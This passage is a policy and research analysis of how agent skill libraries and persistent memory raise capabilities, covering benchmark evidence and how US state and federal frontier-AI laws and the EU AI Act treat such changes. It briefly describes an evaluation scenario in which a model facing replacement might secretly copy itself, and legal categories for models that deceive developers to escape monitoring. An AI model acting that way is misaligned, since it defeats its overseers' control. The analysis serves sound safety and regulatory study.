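Lenton and colleagues used mostly small models, 200 puzzles and the easiest ARC test, and they acknowledge that stronger models may choose better what to store. The first author works for a company that builds agent systems, though the scaffolds in the study came from elsewhere. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a more favourable result on the same family of puzzles, where a system with a library of reusable concepts scored 77.1% at about $2.56 a puzzle. That score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the library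 contributed.

For the invented product whose score rises from 10% to 45%, it matters how closely the hazardous tests resemble the customers' work. If breaking into a test network takes the same steps as maintaining a real one, saved programs could help as much as they did with practised rules. If it needs a different plan, *Continual-ARC* suggests the library might add almost nothing.

### Skills written by people and by models

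Professional tasks give a better idea of how useful a skill library is at work. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering. Each skill was a folder of instructions that could also contain programs, templates and reference material. People wrote each skill for a general type of problem, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer.

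Across 18 pairings of model and scaffold, human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. A randomly chosen skill would probably help less, because the reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Skills also add text to the context, so some of the gain may come from extra information of any kind.

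Li and colleagues also had three of these agents write their own skills before starting each task. The agents scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than they did without skills. Some never opened what they had written, some spent so much effort writing that they had too little left for the task, and others followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. In an earlier release of SkillsBench, the average loss was only 1.3 points, which is the figure cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills.

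But this experiment is less like a growing library than it seems. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that each agent wrote its skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. The agents had no chance to practise, whereas the library in the running example holds procedures that have already worked for customers.

Models can also write good skills if they have a way to improve them. *Skill$^{\infty}$* (2026) describes a method that automatically optimises a generic skill. The optimised skills had a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for self-written skills without this optimisation. The method builds task-specific knowledge, so it may not help with other kinds of task. Even so, the poor results for self-written skills should not reassure regulators much, because those skills were first drafts.

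### Converting a gain into training compute

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so a regulator might want to express them all in terms of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to do this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their figures are for models that are now several generations old, but the method is still useful.

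The measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and the same model scores p* after someone adds a tool or scaffold. The researcher estimates C′, the compute needed to train a similar model that scores p* without the addition. Then:

CEG = C′ / C

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored higher on a coding test with a scaffold called LATS than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompting. LATS tries many possible solutions, tests them and learns from the failures. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS also used about 80 times as much computing per answer, so the gain reflects both a better scaffold and much more computing.

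Memory gave less consistent results. On one dataset, a model with 172 million weights that could retrieve stored text predicted the next word better than a model with 7.5 billion, about 43 times as many. On two other datasets, retrieval added almost nothing. The smaller model had also been trained briefly to use its memory, which changed its weights.

Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20, similar to the range Heim and Koessler quoted in their case for compute thresholds. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make the whole system as useful as a model trained with five times the compute, because a tool often helps with only one kind of task.

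The method doesn't work when a model can't do a task at all without tools, because nobody can say how much more training would have been enough. Astra's gain has no compute equivalent yet either, because no model has reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold. To calculate one for the invented library, researchers would have to run the hazardous-capability tests on a series of similar models of increasing size and find which one scored 45% without the library. The result would be directly relevant to legal thresholds set in FLOP.

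### Whether the gains last

A library may become less useful as it grows. In SkillsBench, agents gained 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three skills, but only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Skills with very long documentation added 0.7 points. One reason Gu cites for such limits is that models pay less attention to each part of a long text and tend to favour what comes at the beginning or end.

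The agent also has to find the right entry. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran SkillsBench but made it harder to choose the right skill. Agents did best when they were told to load the right skills. Scores dropped substantially when agents had to choose for themselves, and when the folder also contained distracting skills. In another version, agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. A library of 3,000 entries would pose a similar problem. By month six, a stronger scaffold might help more than another thousand skills.

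More editing does not always improve a memory. Lenton and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on ARC-style puzzles in which a memory helped at first but got worse as the model kept rewriting it.

New models also achieve some of the gains from skills without using them. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.1% without skills and 53.1% with them in a scaffold called OpenHands. Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 45.7% without skills in the same scaffold, an improvement equal to about a third of Opus 4.7's gain from skills. Skills added 8.4 points to Opus 4.8's score, compared with 11.1 for Opus 4.7.

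But absorption isn't complete. Astra did far better than Sol on the standard scaffold, yet the provider's scaffold still added 36 points. A company can also attach its existing skill library to its next model, and on release day the library would supply any ability in it that the new model hasn't absorbed.

### Whether a test of the model predicts the agent

In SkillsBench, systems that score higher without skills also tend to score higher with them, with a correlation of about 0.84 across the 18 pairings. A test without skills is therefore a reasonable guide to which systems are stronger overall, but a prediction based on it can be about 10 points too high or too low for a particular system.

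Testing models without skills can change how they rank. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 41.1% without skills, ahead of GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 32.7%. With skills, Gemini rose to 48.2% and GLM to 58.4%. The scaffold matters too. A regulator who tested Claude Opus 4.7 only without skills would have seen almost no difference between running it in Claude Code, where it scored 43.0%, and in OpenHands, where it scored 42.1%. With identical skills, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands.

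Predicting what an agent will choose to do may be harder than predicting what it can do. Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model behaves.

In one example, a questionnaire tells the model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent at that company might find the same fact in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a file list. It would have to notice the email, work out what it meant and take several actions through its tools, rather than answer yes or no. An agent with a memory store would also read notes from earlier sessions, which questionnaires don't normally include.

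Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and say the question is still open. Their argument concerns tendencies, so it doesn't show that capability tests fail in the same way. Together with the SkillsBench results, though, it gives regulators good reason to test the product people will use.

### The missing test

None of these experiments measured hazardous capabilities with a store that had grown through use. The closest is a set of seven cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench, where human-written skills raised the average success rate from 29.5% to 48.4%. On one of them, detecting intruders, the rate rose from zero to 81.5%. These are ordinary professional tasks, so the result shows only that written procedures can add a lot in a field close to the one lawmakers worry about.

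A direct test would compare the same weights under several conditions:

- The agent has an empty skill library.
- The agent has a library from six months of real use, and chooses its own entries.
- The agent has the same library, but an expert picks the relevant entries for each task.
- The agent has an equally large library of unrelated skills, to check whether extra text alone changes the score.

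Testers would have to keep the scaffold, reasoning effort and number of attempts the same throughout, and turn saving off. They would write the hazardous tasks separately from the customers' work and run them on an isolated copy. The third condition matters because a determined attacker could search the library by hand. If scores rose only in that condition, the main danger would be someone copying and searching the library, rather than ordinary use.

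The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 45% would take about 22 different tasks, but detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680. A small set of tests could therefore detect a jump as large as the one in the running example, but would probably miss a rise of only a few percentage points.

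## Whether US frontier laws cover memory and skills

Suppose the developer in the running example runs that test in month six and finds that its product now passes 45% of the hazardous-capability tests. In the United States, whether it must tell anyone depends on what a few words mean. California, New York and Illinois require a new public report when a company deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The definitions in these laws do not mention memory, skills or scaffolds.

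On a narrow reading, a model is the trained weights plus the code that runs them. The library is separate software, so the model in month six is still the one the company released. On a broad reading, a model is the working system built on those weights, so a library that changes what the system can do also changes the model. This analysis assumes the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that all the state duties apply.

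### What California means by a model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is an "artificial intelligence model" trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. An artificial intelligence model is an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments.

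The word "system" is the best support for the broad reading. A file of weights cannot infer anything until software loads and runs it, so the definition has to include some software. A model's autonomy also depends largely on its scaffold. The law also describes frontier models "engaging in conduct" and circumventing oversight, which they can do only through tools. The drafters wrote "model weights" where they meant weights alone, and they defined a weight as a parameter "in a frontier model", so a model must be more than its weights.

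The word "trained" supports the narrow reading, because developers train weights, while the agent writes the text and code in a skill library. The compute total also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like the ones before it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change weights, so the "other" modifications are probably changes to weights too. The clause also counts what "the developer applies", whereas in the running example customers' work filled the library.

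This clause would rarely change whether a model crosses the 10^26 threshold. The hypothetical library took about 6 × 10^21 operations, so even a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 would need about 170 such libraries to cross it. The clause is more useful as evidence of what the drafters meant by modifying a model.

Two other passages favour the narrow reading. Under the law, a developer deploys a frontier model by offering it to outsiders who can use, modify or copy it, or combine it "with other software". There would be less need to mention other software if scaffolds and stores were already part of the model. A supporter of the broad reading could reply that "other software" means the customer's software, such as a payroll program, not the product the developer sells. The bill's official digest also describes an existing California law on training data, which applies to a generative AI "system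 or service" and to substantial modifications of either, so the Legislature knew that wording when it chose "model" for SB 53.

The definition's history also weakens the argument from "system". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, used the same words to define "artificial intelligence" in general, and SB 53 later applied them to "artificial intelligence model". The drafters may have reused a stock definition without meaning to extend "model" to whole products.

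The narrow reading seems slightly better on the definitions alone. But SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings include the need to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. The broad reading also would not bring in small companies, because a company must still have trained a model above the threshold.

### Who decides that a model has changed enough

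SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the bill became law, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks.

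The company is therefore the first to interpret the phrase. If its framework lists new memory features as a trigger, failing to report one would breach both the reporting duty and the duty to follow its own framework. If the framework lists only new weights, the company could follow it and still breach the reporting duty, because its criteria cannot change what the statute requires. A court would probably respect reasonable criteria, but detailed criteria give the Attorney General more to enforce, so companies have a reason to keep them vague.

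If the library did count, this would matter because a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company could redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it would have to describe the redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allowed.

### Switching on a memory feature

In a variation of the running example, the product has no memory at release. In month three, the developer turns on a feature that saves successful procedures and loads them in later sessions.

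This is the easier case for the broad reading. The developer chooses when to make the change and can publish a report the same day. Customers get a system that can accumulate ability, which the earlier one could not. A company could still argue that it has not released a new version of the model, since the name and checksum are the same, and has only combined the model with other software.

On the day the feature goes live, the store is empty and the product still passes 10% of the hazardous-capability tests, so the company could argue in good faith that the change is not yet substantial. If it did publish a report, the report could give the 10% figure, and the law would not clearly require an update when the score reached 45%. The company would have to test with a trial library to warn readers of the rise.

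### Letting the library grow

In the original example, the library is switched on from release day and fills up over time. A supporter of the broad reading would say that the company makes its product available to new customers every day, and that by month six the product it makes available is substantially different from the one it released. Each day adds only about 16 entries, but a court could consider them together.

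The timing makes this hard to apply. The report is due before or at the same time as deployment, so the deadline would fall just before the company offered the version that crossed the line. The company could identify that version only by testing continually, which the law doesn't require. A court may be reluctant to penalise a company for missing a deadline that nobody could have identified in advance. The narrow reading is therefore stronger here than for the memory feature, even though all the added capability comes from the growth.

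The argument that the developer is not deploying the changed system is even stronger if each customer keeps a private library. SB 53 treats modification as one of the things a third party may do with a deployed model, so the customer would be the one modifying the system.

### Risks from use

Other duties in SB 53 apply even if the model is not modified. A safety framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, which includes risk from the development or "use" of a frontier model. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. An unchanged model used with a dangerous library can create such a risk, so a framework that ignores stores would be incomplete even on the narrow reading.

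SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework, which describes its methods, at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", but does not require it to rerun the capability tests. Developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company whose staff use an agent and its skill library would have little to send if it had not assessed that risk.

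Coverage also depends on the type of harm. California's law counts a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An attack probably meets that condition if a criminal names a target and leaves the agent to work alone, but probably not if the criminal approves each step. The law also counts expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with hacking. Its remaining category is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Some of the tests the product passes in month six could therefore show a danger outside the legal definition.

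SB 53 also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This would protect a developer whose model merely started someone else's hacking program. The exclusion fits a skill library less well, because the model wrote the entries and chooses among them during an attack. Testers could measure the model's contribution by attaching the same library to a much weaker model. If the weaker model also reached about 45%, the developer could argue that its frontier model added little during the attack, although the frontier model would still have written the programs. If the weaker model stayed near zero, the developer would have difficulty using the exclusion.

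Two further rules could help once somebody inside the company knows about the higher score. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the company learned of the 45% score and kept advertising the 10% score, it would risk breaking this rule whether or not the library counted as part of the model. The law also protects employees who assess critical safety risks and report them to the Attorney General. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but they do not have to show that anyone modified the model.

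### Incidents and stolen libraries

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury. Someone who stole a copy of the 3,000-entry library could reproduce the added ability on another installation, but the theft would not be an incident of this kind. The duty to describe cybersecurity practices likewise concerns unreleased model weights.

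The other kinds of incident do not depend on weights. They include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially increased risk. A disaster caused with the help of the stolen library could qualify as the first kind, but the state would not hear about the theft until after the harm.

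### The vetoed bill that covered tools and data

SB 1047 would have made these questions much easier. It applied to a "covered model derivative" as well as the original model, and it listed a copy "combined with other software" as one type of derivative. It also defined a post-training modification as changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including by giving it access to tools or data. A memory store is data and a skill library contains programs, so the bill's text would have covered both variations of the running example.

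The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) shows that the June 2024 draft already counted access to tools and data, and the version that passed both houses in August kept that wording.

Using these definitions, the bill would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, explaining how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. The developer would then have had to re-evaluate its procedures, safeguards and the system's capabilities every year, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It could not have offered a model or derivative to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. In the running example, the yearly review might not have been due by month six, but this prohibition would have applied throughout.

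Its incident rules were also broader, covering a critical failure of the controls that limit changes to a model or derivative if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A developer might therefore have had to report an attacker breaking into the system and altering the library, even if the weights were unchanged.

Supporters of the narrow reading can point out that the Legislature had explicit wording for tools, data and other software in 2024 and left it out in 2025. That is good evidence, but it would be stronger if legislators had deleted the words from SB 53 itself. SB 53 is a separate and much lighter bill, written to follow the recommendations of an expert group that the governor convened after he vetoed the 2024 bill. The Assembly committee's list of ways legislators narrowed SB 53 includes removing independent audits, lowering fines and refining definitions,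 but does not mention tools or stores.

The 2024 approach would have required developers to take reasonable care even over products they had never seen, because almost every product built on a covered model combines it with other software. SB 1047 limited some duties, such as keeping the ability to shut a system down, to derivatives the developer controlled. A similar limit would suit memory and skill stores, because it would cover a library on the developer's servers but not one on a customer's laptop.

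### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, repeats California's definitions of a model, a frontier model and deployment almost word for word. It also has the same reporting requirement for substantially modified versions and the same exclusion for harm in combination with other software. The arguments above therefore apply to New York's law too, except that the broad reading has one fewer argument in its favor, because New York's text has no instruction to construe it liberally.

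New York can settle the question more easily, however, because the new office in its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could state that a persistent memory feature is a substantial modification, or ask for fresh test results at fixed intervals. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), California's law gives its agency no similar power. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain "or otherwise materially modify" frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them, but does not say whether adding tools counts.

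New York's amendments also removed some protections that would have helped in the running example. Cooley reports that the amended act no longer bans deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm and no longer has its own whistleblower protections. The amended act lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, so a company could blame the customers whose work filled the library.

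Illinois enacted the third law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely tracks the definitions of the other two, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same compute clause, including "other material modifications". The one relevant difference is in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text from before the governor signed it, which defines "artificial intelligence" by reference to another state law but does not define "artificial intelligence model". Under that text, the broad reading would lose its direct link between "model" and "machine-based system".

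Illinois's audits may produce the first outside opinions on this question. Under the engrossed text, from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports. If the auditor learned that the developer had switched on memory without publishing a report, the auditor would have to decide whether that was a deviation. The developer would then have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit in the federal bill would check only whether a developer followed its own framework.

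### The federal bill

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published on Rep. Trahan's website, comes closest to explicitly covering a memory feature. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model weight and "adding a new feature".

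A memory feature fits well because it is new, the developer adds it, and it resembles a fine-tuning option in letting a product adapt to a customer's work after release. The company's best defence would be that the change needs no risk assessment because the product still scores 10% on the first day. That defence is somewhat circular, because the company can rule out the need for a risk assessment only by finding out what a filled store could do, which is itself a risk assessment.

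Growth in the library fits the definition less well, because a larger library does not obviously change how the company deploys the model, and no feature is new in month six. Under the broad reading, the rise to 45% would have to count as a change in what the company makes available. This is harder to argue under a definition based on deployment than under one based on capability.

The definition of "substantial modification" also fits poorly with the bill's compute threshold, which counts computing for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". That phrase treats fine-tuning as a kind of substantial modification, but the definition concerns deployment, not training. The drafters may have used the term in two senses. If the definition applied fully to the threshold, compute spent on adding features would count towards 10^26, though the amount would usually be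 tiny.

The Commerce Department would settle much of this. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue criteria for when a modification is substantial, after public notice and comment. The criteria could list persistent memory, shared skill libraries or a given rise in standard test scores. They could also exclude ordinary product updates, which companies would ask for, since "adding a new feature" on its own could cover a change as small as a new button.

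If a library did trigger a federal report, smaller developers would have to disclose more than California requires. California lets a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue report only basic facts, such as a model's languages, release date and intended uses. The federal report would cover capabilities and risk assessments for every frontier developer, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

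The bill is broader than California's law in two other respects. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available, so a human attacker's supervision would not exempt the case. Its incident rules cover any unauthorised access to model weights, even if no one is hurt, but they do not mention theft of a library. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict a model's deployment for up to 90 days at a time after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would not depend on the model having been modified, and it might require detaching the library.

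### The November rewriting

Rep. Trahan's November rewrite, which would leave stronger state laws in force, may replace the July text. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the rewrite would also expand the reporting of safety incidents, and she may advance it without Rep. Obernolte. Their summary does not mention a change to "substantial modification".

The choice between the narrow and broad readings would matter more under the new rule on state laws. The July text would have displaced the state frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, leaving one federal definition to interpret. The new rule would displace only weaker state laws, so a court would have to decide whether California's reporting duty was weaker than the federal one. On the narrow reading, it would be weaker for new features, because a memory feature would need a federal report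 but not a Californian one. On the broad reading, the two duties could be about equal.

The expanded incident rules could help if they covered theft of or tampering with a memory or skill store. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which makes a stricter bill more likely in the next Congress.

### How each text treats the running example

| Law or bill | The developer switches on memory | The library simply grows |
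|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report due on the broad reading, none on the narrow | Weak case for a report, because no date triggers it |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, unless the state office makes a rule | As in California, but the office could require regular updates |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, with auditors checking from 2028 | As in California, though an auditor might raise it |
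| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably a "new feature", if it calls for a risk assessment | Unclear until the Commerce Department writes its criteria |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Covered as access to data or tools | Covered, with a review of capabilities every year |

### What would settle the reading

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under the state's safety provisions, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. In such a case, a court could rule on what "substantially modified" means. The best test would be a case against a company that had switched on memory, measured a large rise in dangerous ability and published nothing. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller ones must also file reports. New York's penalty clause also covers only large developers, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

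Companies' frameworks could settle part of the question sooner. If most large developers listed persistent memory and new tools as reasons to reassess a model, a company that left them out would find it harder to defend its criteria as reasonable. SB 53 also requires each framework to describe how the company takes account of industry-consensus best practices.

California's yearly review is less promising. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "deploy", "artificial intelligence model" or "substantially modified". The department could propose that a frontier model include the tools and stores its developer supplies, but the review's criteria favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before it trains or deploys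 a model, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets all three criteria reasonably well, while the contents of a library six months after release meet them poorly.

Only the Legislature can act on the recommendations. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators replaced that power with the yearly report, according to the Assembly committee. New York will publish its own reports from 2028, and Illinois will do so from 2029 under its engrossed text. Those reports can recommend changes to any part of each state's law.

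A one-sentence amendment would cover the memory feature. California could borrow from SB 1047 and provide that a developer substantially modifies a model when it gives the model new access to tools or stored data in a way that materially raises its capabilities. For a library that simply grows, the law would also need a testing schedule. It could require large developers to repeat their dangerous-capability tests every three months, with any store they control attached to the model, and to publish a new report when the results rise by a set amount.

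## Whether the EU AI Act covers memory and skills

The EU already has something close to that testing schedule in a code of practice for companies that make the most capable models. The EU AI Act also has separate rules for AI systems, so a skill library outside the model can still be part of a system the law covers. But the strictest rules for systems depend on what people use the product for, and they do not apply until December 2027.

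### Models and systems

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, infers from its input how to generate outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a guide for companies that sell agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret the last phrase as including memory that builds up over time. On that reading, a product is still an AI system as its skill library grows.

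The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The definition mentions training but not tools or memory. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, adds that a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. The Commission's FAQ on agents, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes, classifies an agent as a system because it contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface.

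The boundary between model and system is clearer than in California's law, and the scaffold, tools and library most naturally belong to the system. Some cases are still uncertain. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Act does not settle what counts as a model or how much change creates a new one. For example, a search component that the developer trained together with the weights could belong to either the model or the system.

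The definitions also affect which data rules apply. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and input data as data the system takes in to produce an output. Library entries do not change the model's weights, so they are input data, and the Act's quality rules for the training data of high-risk systems would not cover them.

The Act has no special category for agents. An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), how the Act treats an agent depends on who provides and uses it, for what purpose and at what risk.

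### Dates and enforcement

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards were late.

| Rules for | Apply from | Main supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The Commission, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Systems in high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | The Commission's AI Office if one company made both the model and the system; otherwise usually national authorities |
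| High-risk systems in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

The Commission can now request information from model providers, demand access to a model and order a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Omnibus gives the AI Office similar powers over a company's system when the company, or another in the same group, also made the model. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises, copy its data, order it to keep records and provide access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

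In the running example, one company made both the model and the agent, so the AI Office would supervise both and could obtain the skill library. But it can use these powers only to enforce duties that the Act imposes, and the Act imposes very few for some agents.

### Which models have extra duties

Among model providers, those whose models have systemic risk face the heaviest duties. A model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The criteria for designation, in Annex XIII, include the tools a model has access to. The Commission could therefore consider tools when deciding whether to designate a model, although the decision would still be about the model.

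Under Recital 111, the compute counted towards the threshold includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pretraining, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Compute that customers use to fill a library after release falls outside that description. It is less clear whether compute used to build a trial library before release counts, because the library does improve what the product can do, but this compute would rarely affect the total.

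A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

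The library in the running example took about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 1/5,600 of a third of 10^26. Under the fixed amounts, a company would have to build about 560 such libraries to reach the limit for a model with systemic risk, but only about six for an ordinary model. These comparisons assume that building a library counts as modifying a model, which it probably doesn't, because the practice runs are not training.

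Under the principle, a rise from 10% to 45% on hazardous-capability tests is a large change in capability, but the compute used is far below the indicator's one-third threshold. The threshold is only an indication, so the Commission could set it aside, but it would first have to decide that a change outside the weights can count as a change to the model.

### What the code of practice asks

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, and to assess and mitigate the risks of developing, marketing and using them. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply.

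The chapter is for providers of models, not systems, but under it they should take account of the software into which others may foreseeably integrate a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the chapter's appendix on testing says that testers must try to draw out a model's full ability with methods that match both likely attackers and the model's expected use. These methods include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra computing per answer.

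According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company must send the AI Office a Model Report before it releases a model and review its overall safety framework at least every 12 months. The Code also requires an updated report when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and a material change in how the model is integrated into systems. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months.

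### The running example as a general assistant

Suppose the developer has signed the Code and sells the agent as a general assistant. Its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, so the extra duties apply.

At release, the company would struggle to defend a test of the bare model, because customers will use the model with tools and a library. The Code refers to expected use, which is a good argument for testing with a trial library. But it gives scaffolding and tools only as examples of suitable methods, so a company could attach standard tools, leave the library empty and report the 10% score.

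If the company added the memory feature in month three, the Code would probably require it to update its report before releasing the feature. It is less clear whether California's law would require this.

If the library simply grows, a company that never retests might have no reason to believe anything is wrong. The six-month update solves much of this problem, because the score has reached 45% by the time the update is due. Models are exempt from the update if their capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" (roughly, what their surroundings enable them to do) have not changed. A company could cite the unchanged checksum to claim this exemption, but the argument looks weak because the Code treats new tools as a material change.

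The rules for systems would add little. A general assistant mainly has to tell people they are dealing with an AI and mark the content it generates. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. It does not include a general ability to break into networks, so the hazardous-capability score could reach 90% without making the product high-risk.

### When a system is high-risk, and whose system it is

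A company cannot always avoid the high-risk rules by calling its product a general assistant. The Commission has published draft guidelines on high-risk classification, which are open for comment until 23 July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A clause in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes those uses (datalawgy, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

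*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents over many turns, gives the example of an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. This use makes the agent a high-risk system, and the paper concludes that the provider of that system is the company that sold the agent, unless the company's documents consistently forbid the use. The conclusion is based on the draft, which the Commission may still change.

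A company can be the provider of a system without having trained any model. If a software firm builds a hiring product on another developer's model and sells it under its own name, the firm is the provider of that product, and the developer remains responsible for the model.

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The Omnibus then requires the first provider to hand over technical documentation, warn of known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

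An employer that fills its skill library through normal use of the product would probably not become the provider, because it is using a function the seller designed. Importing thousands of entries from elsewhere would be closer to a modification.

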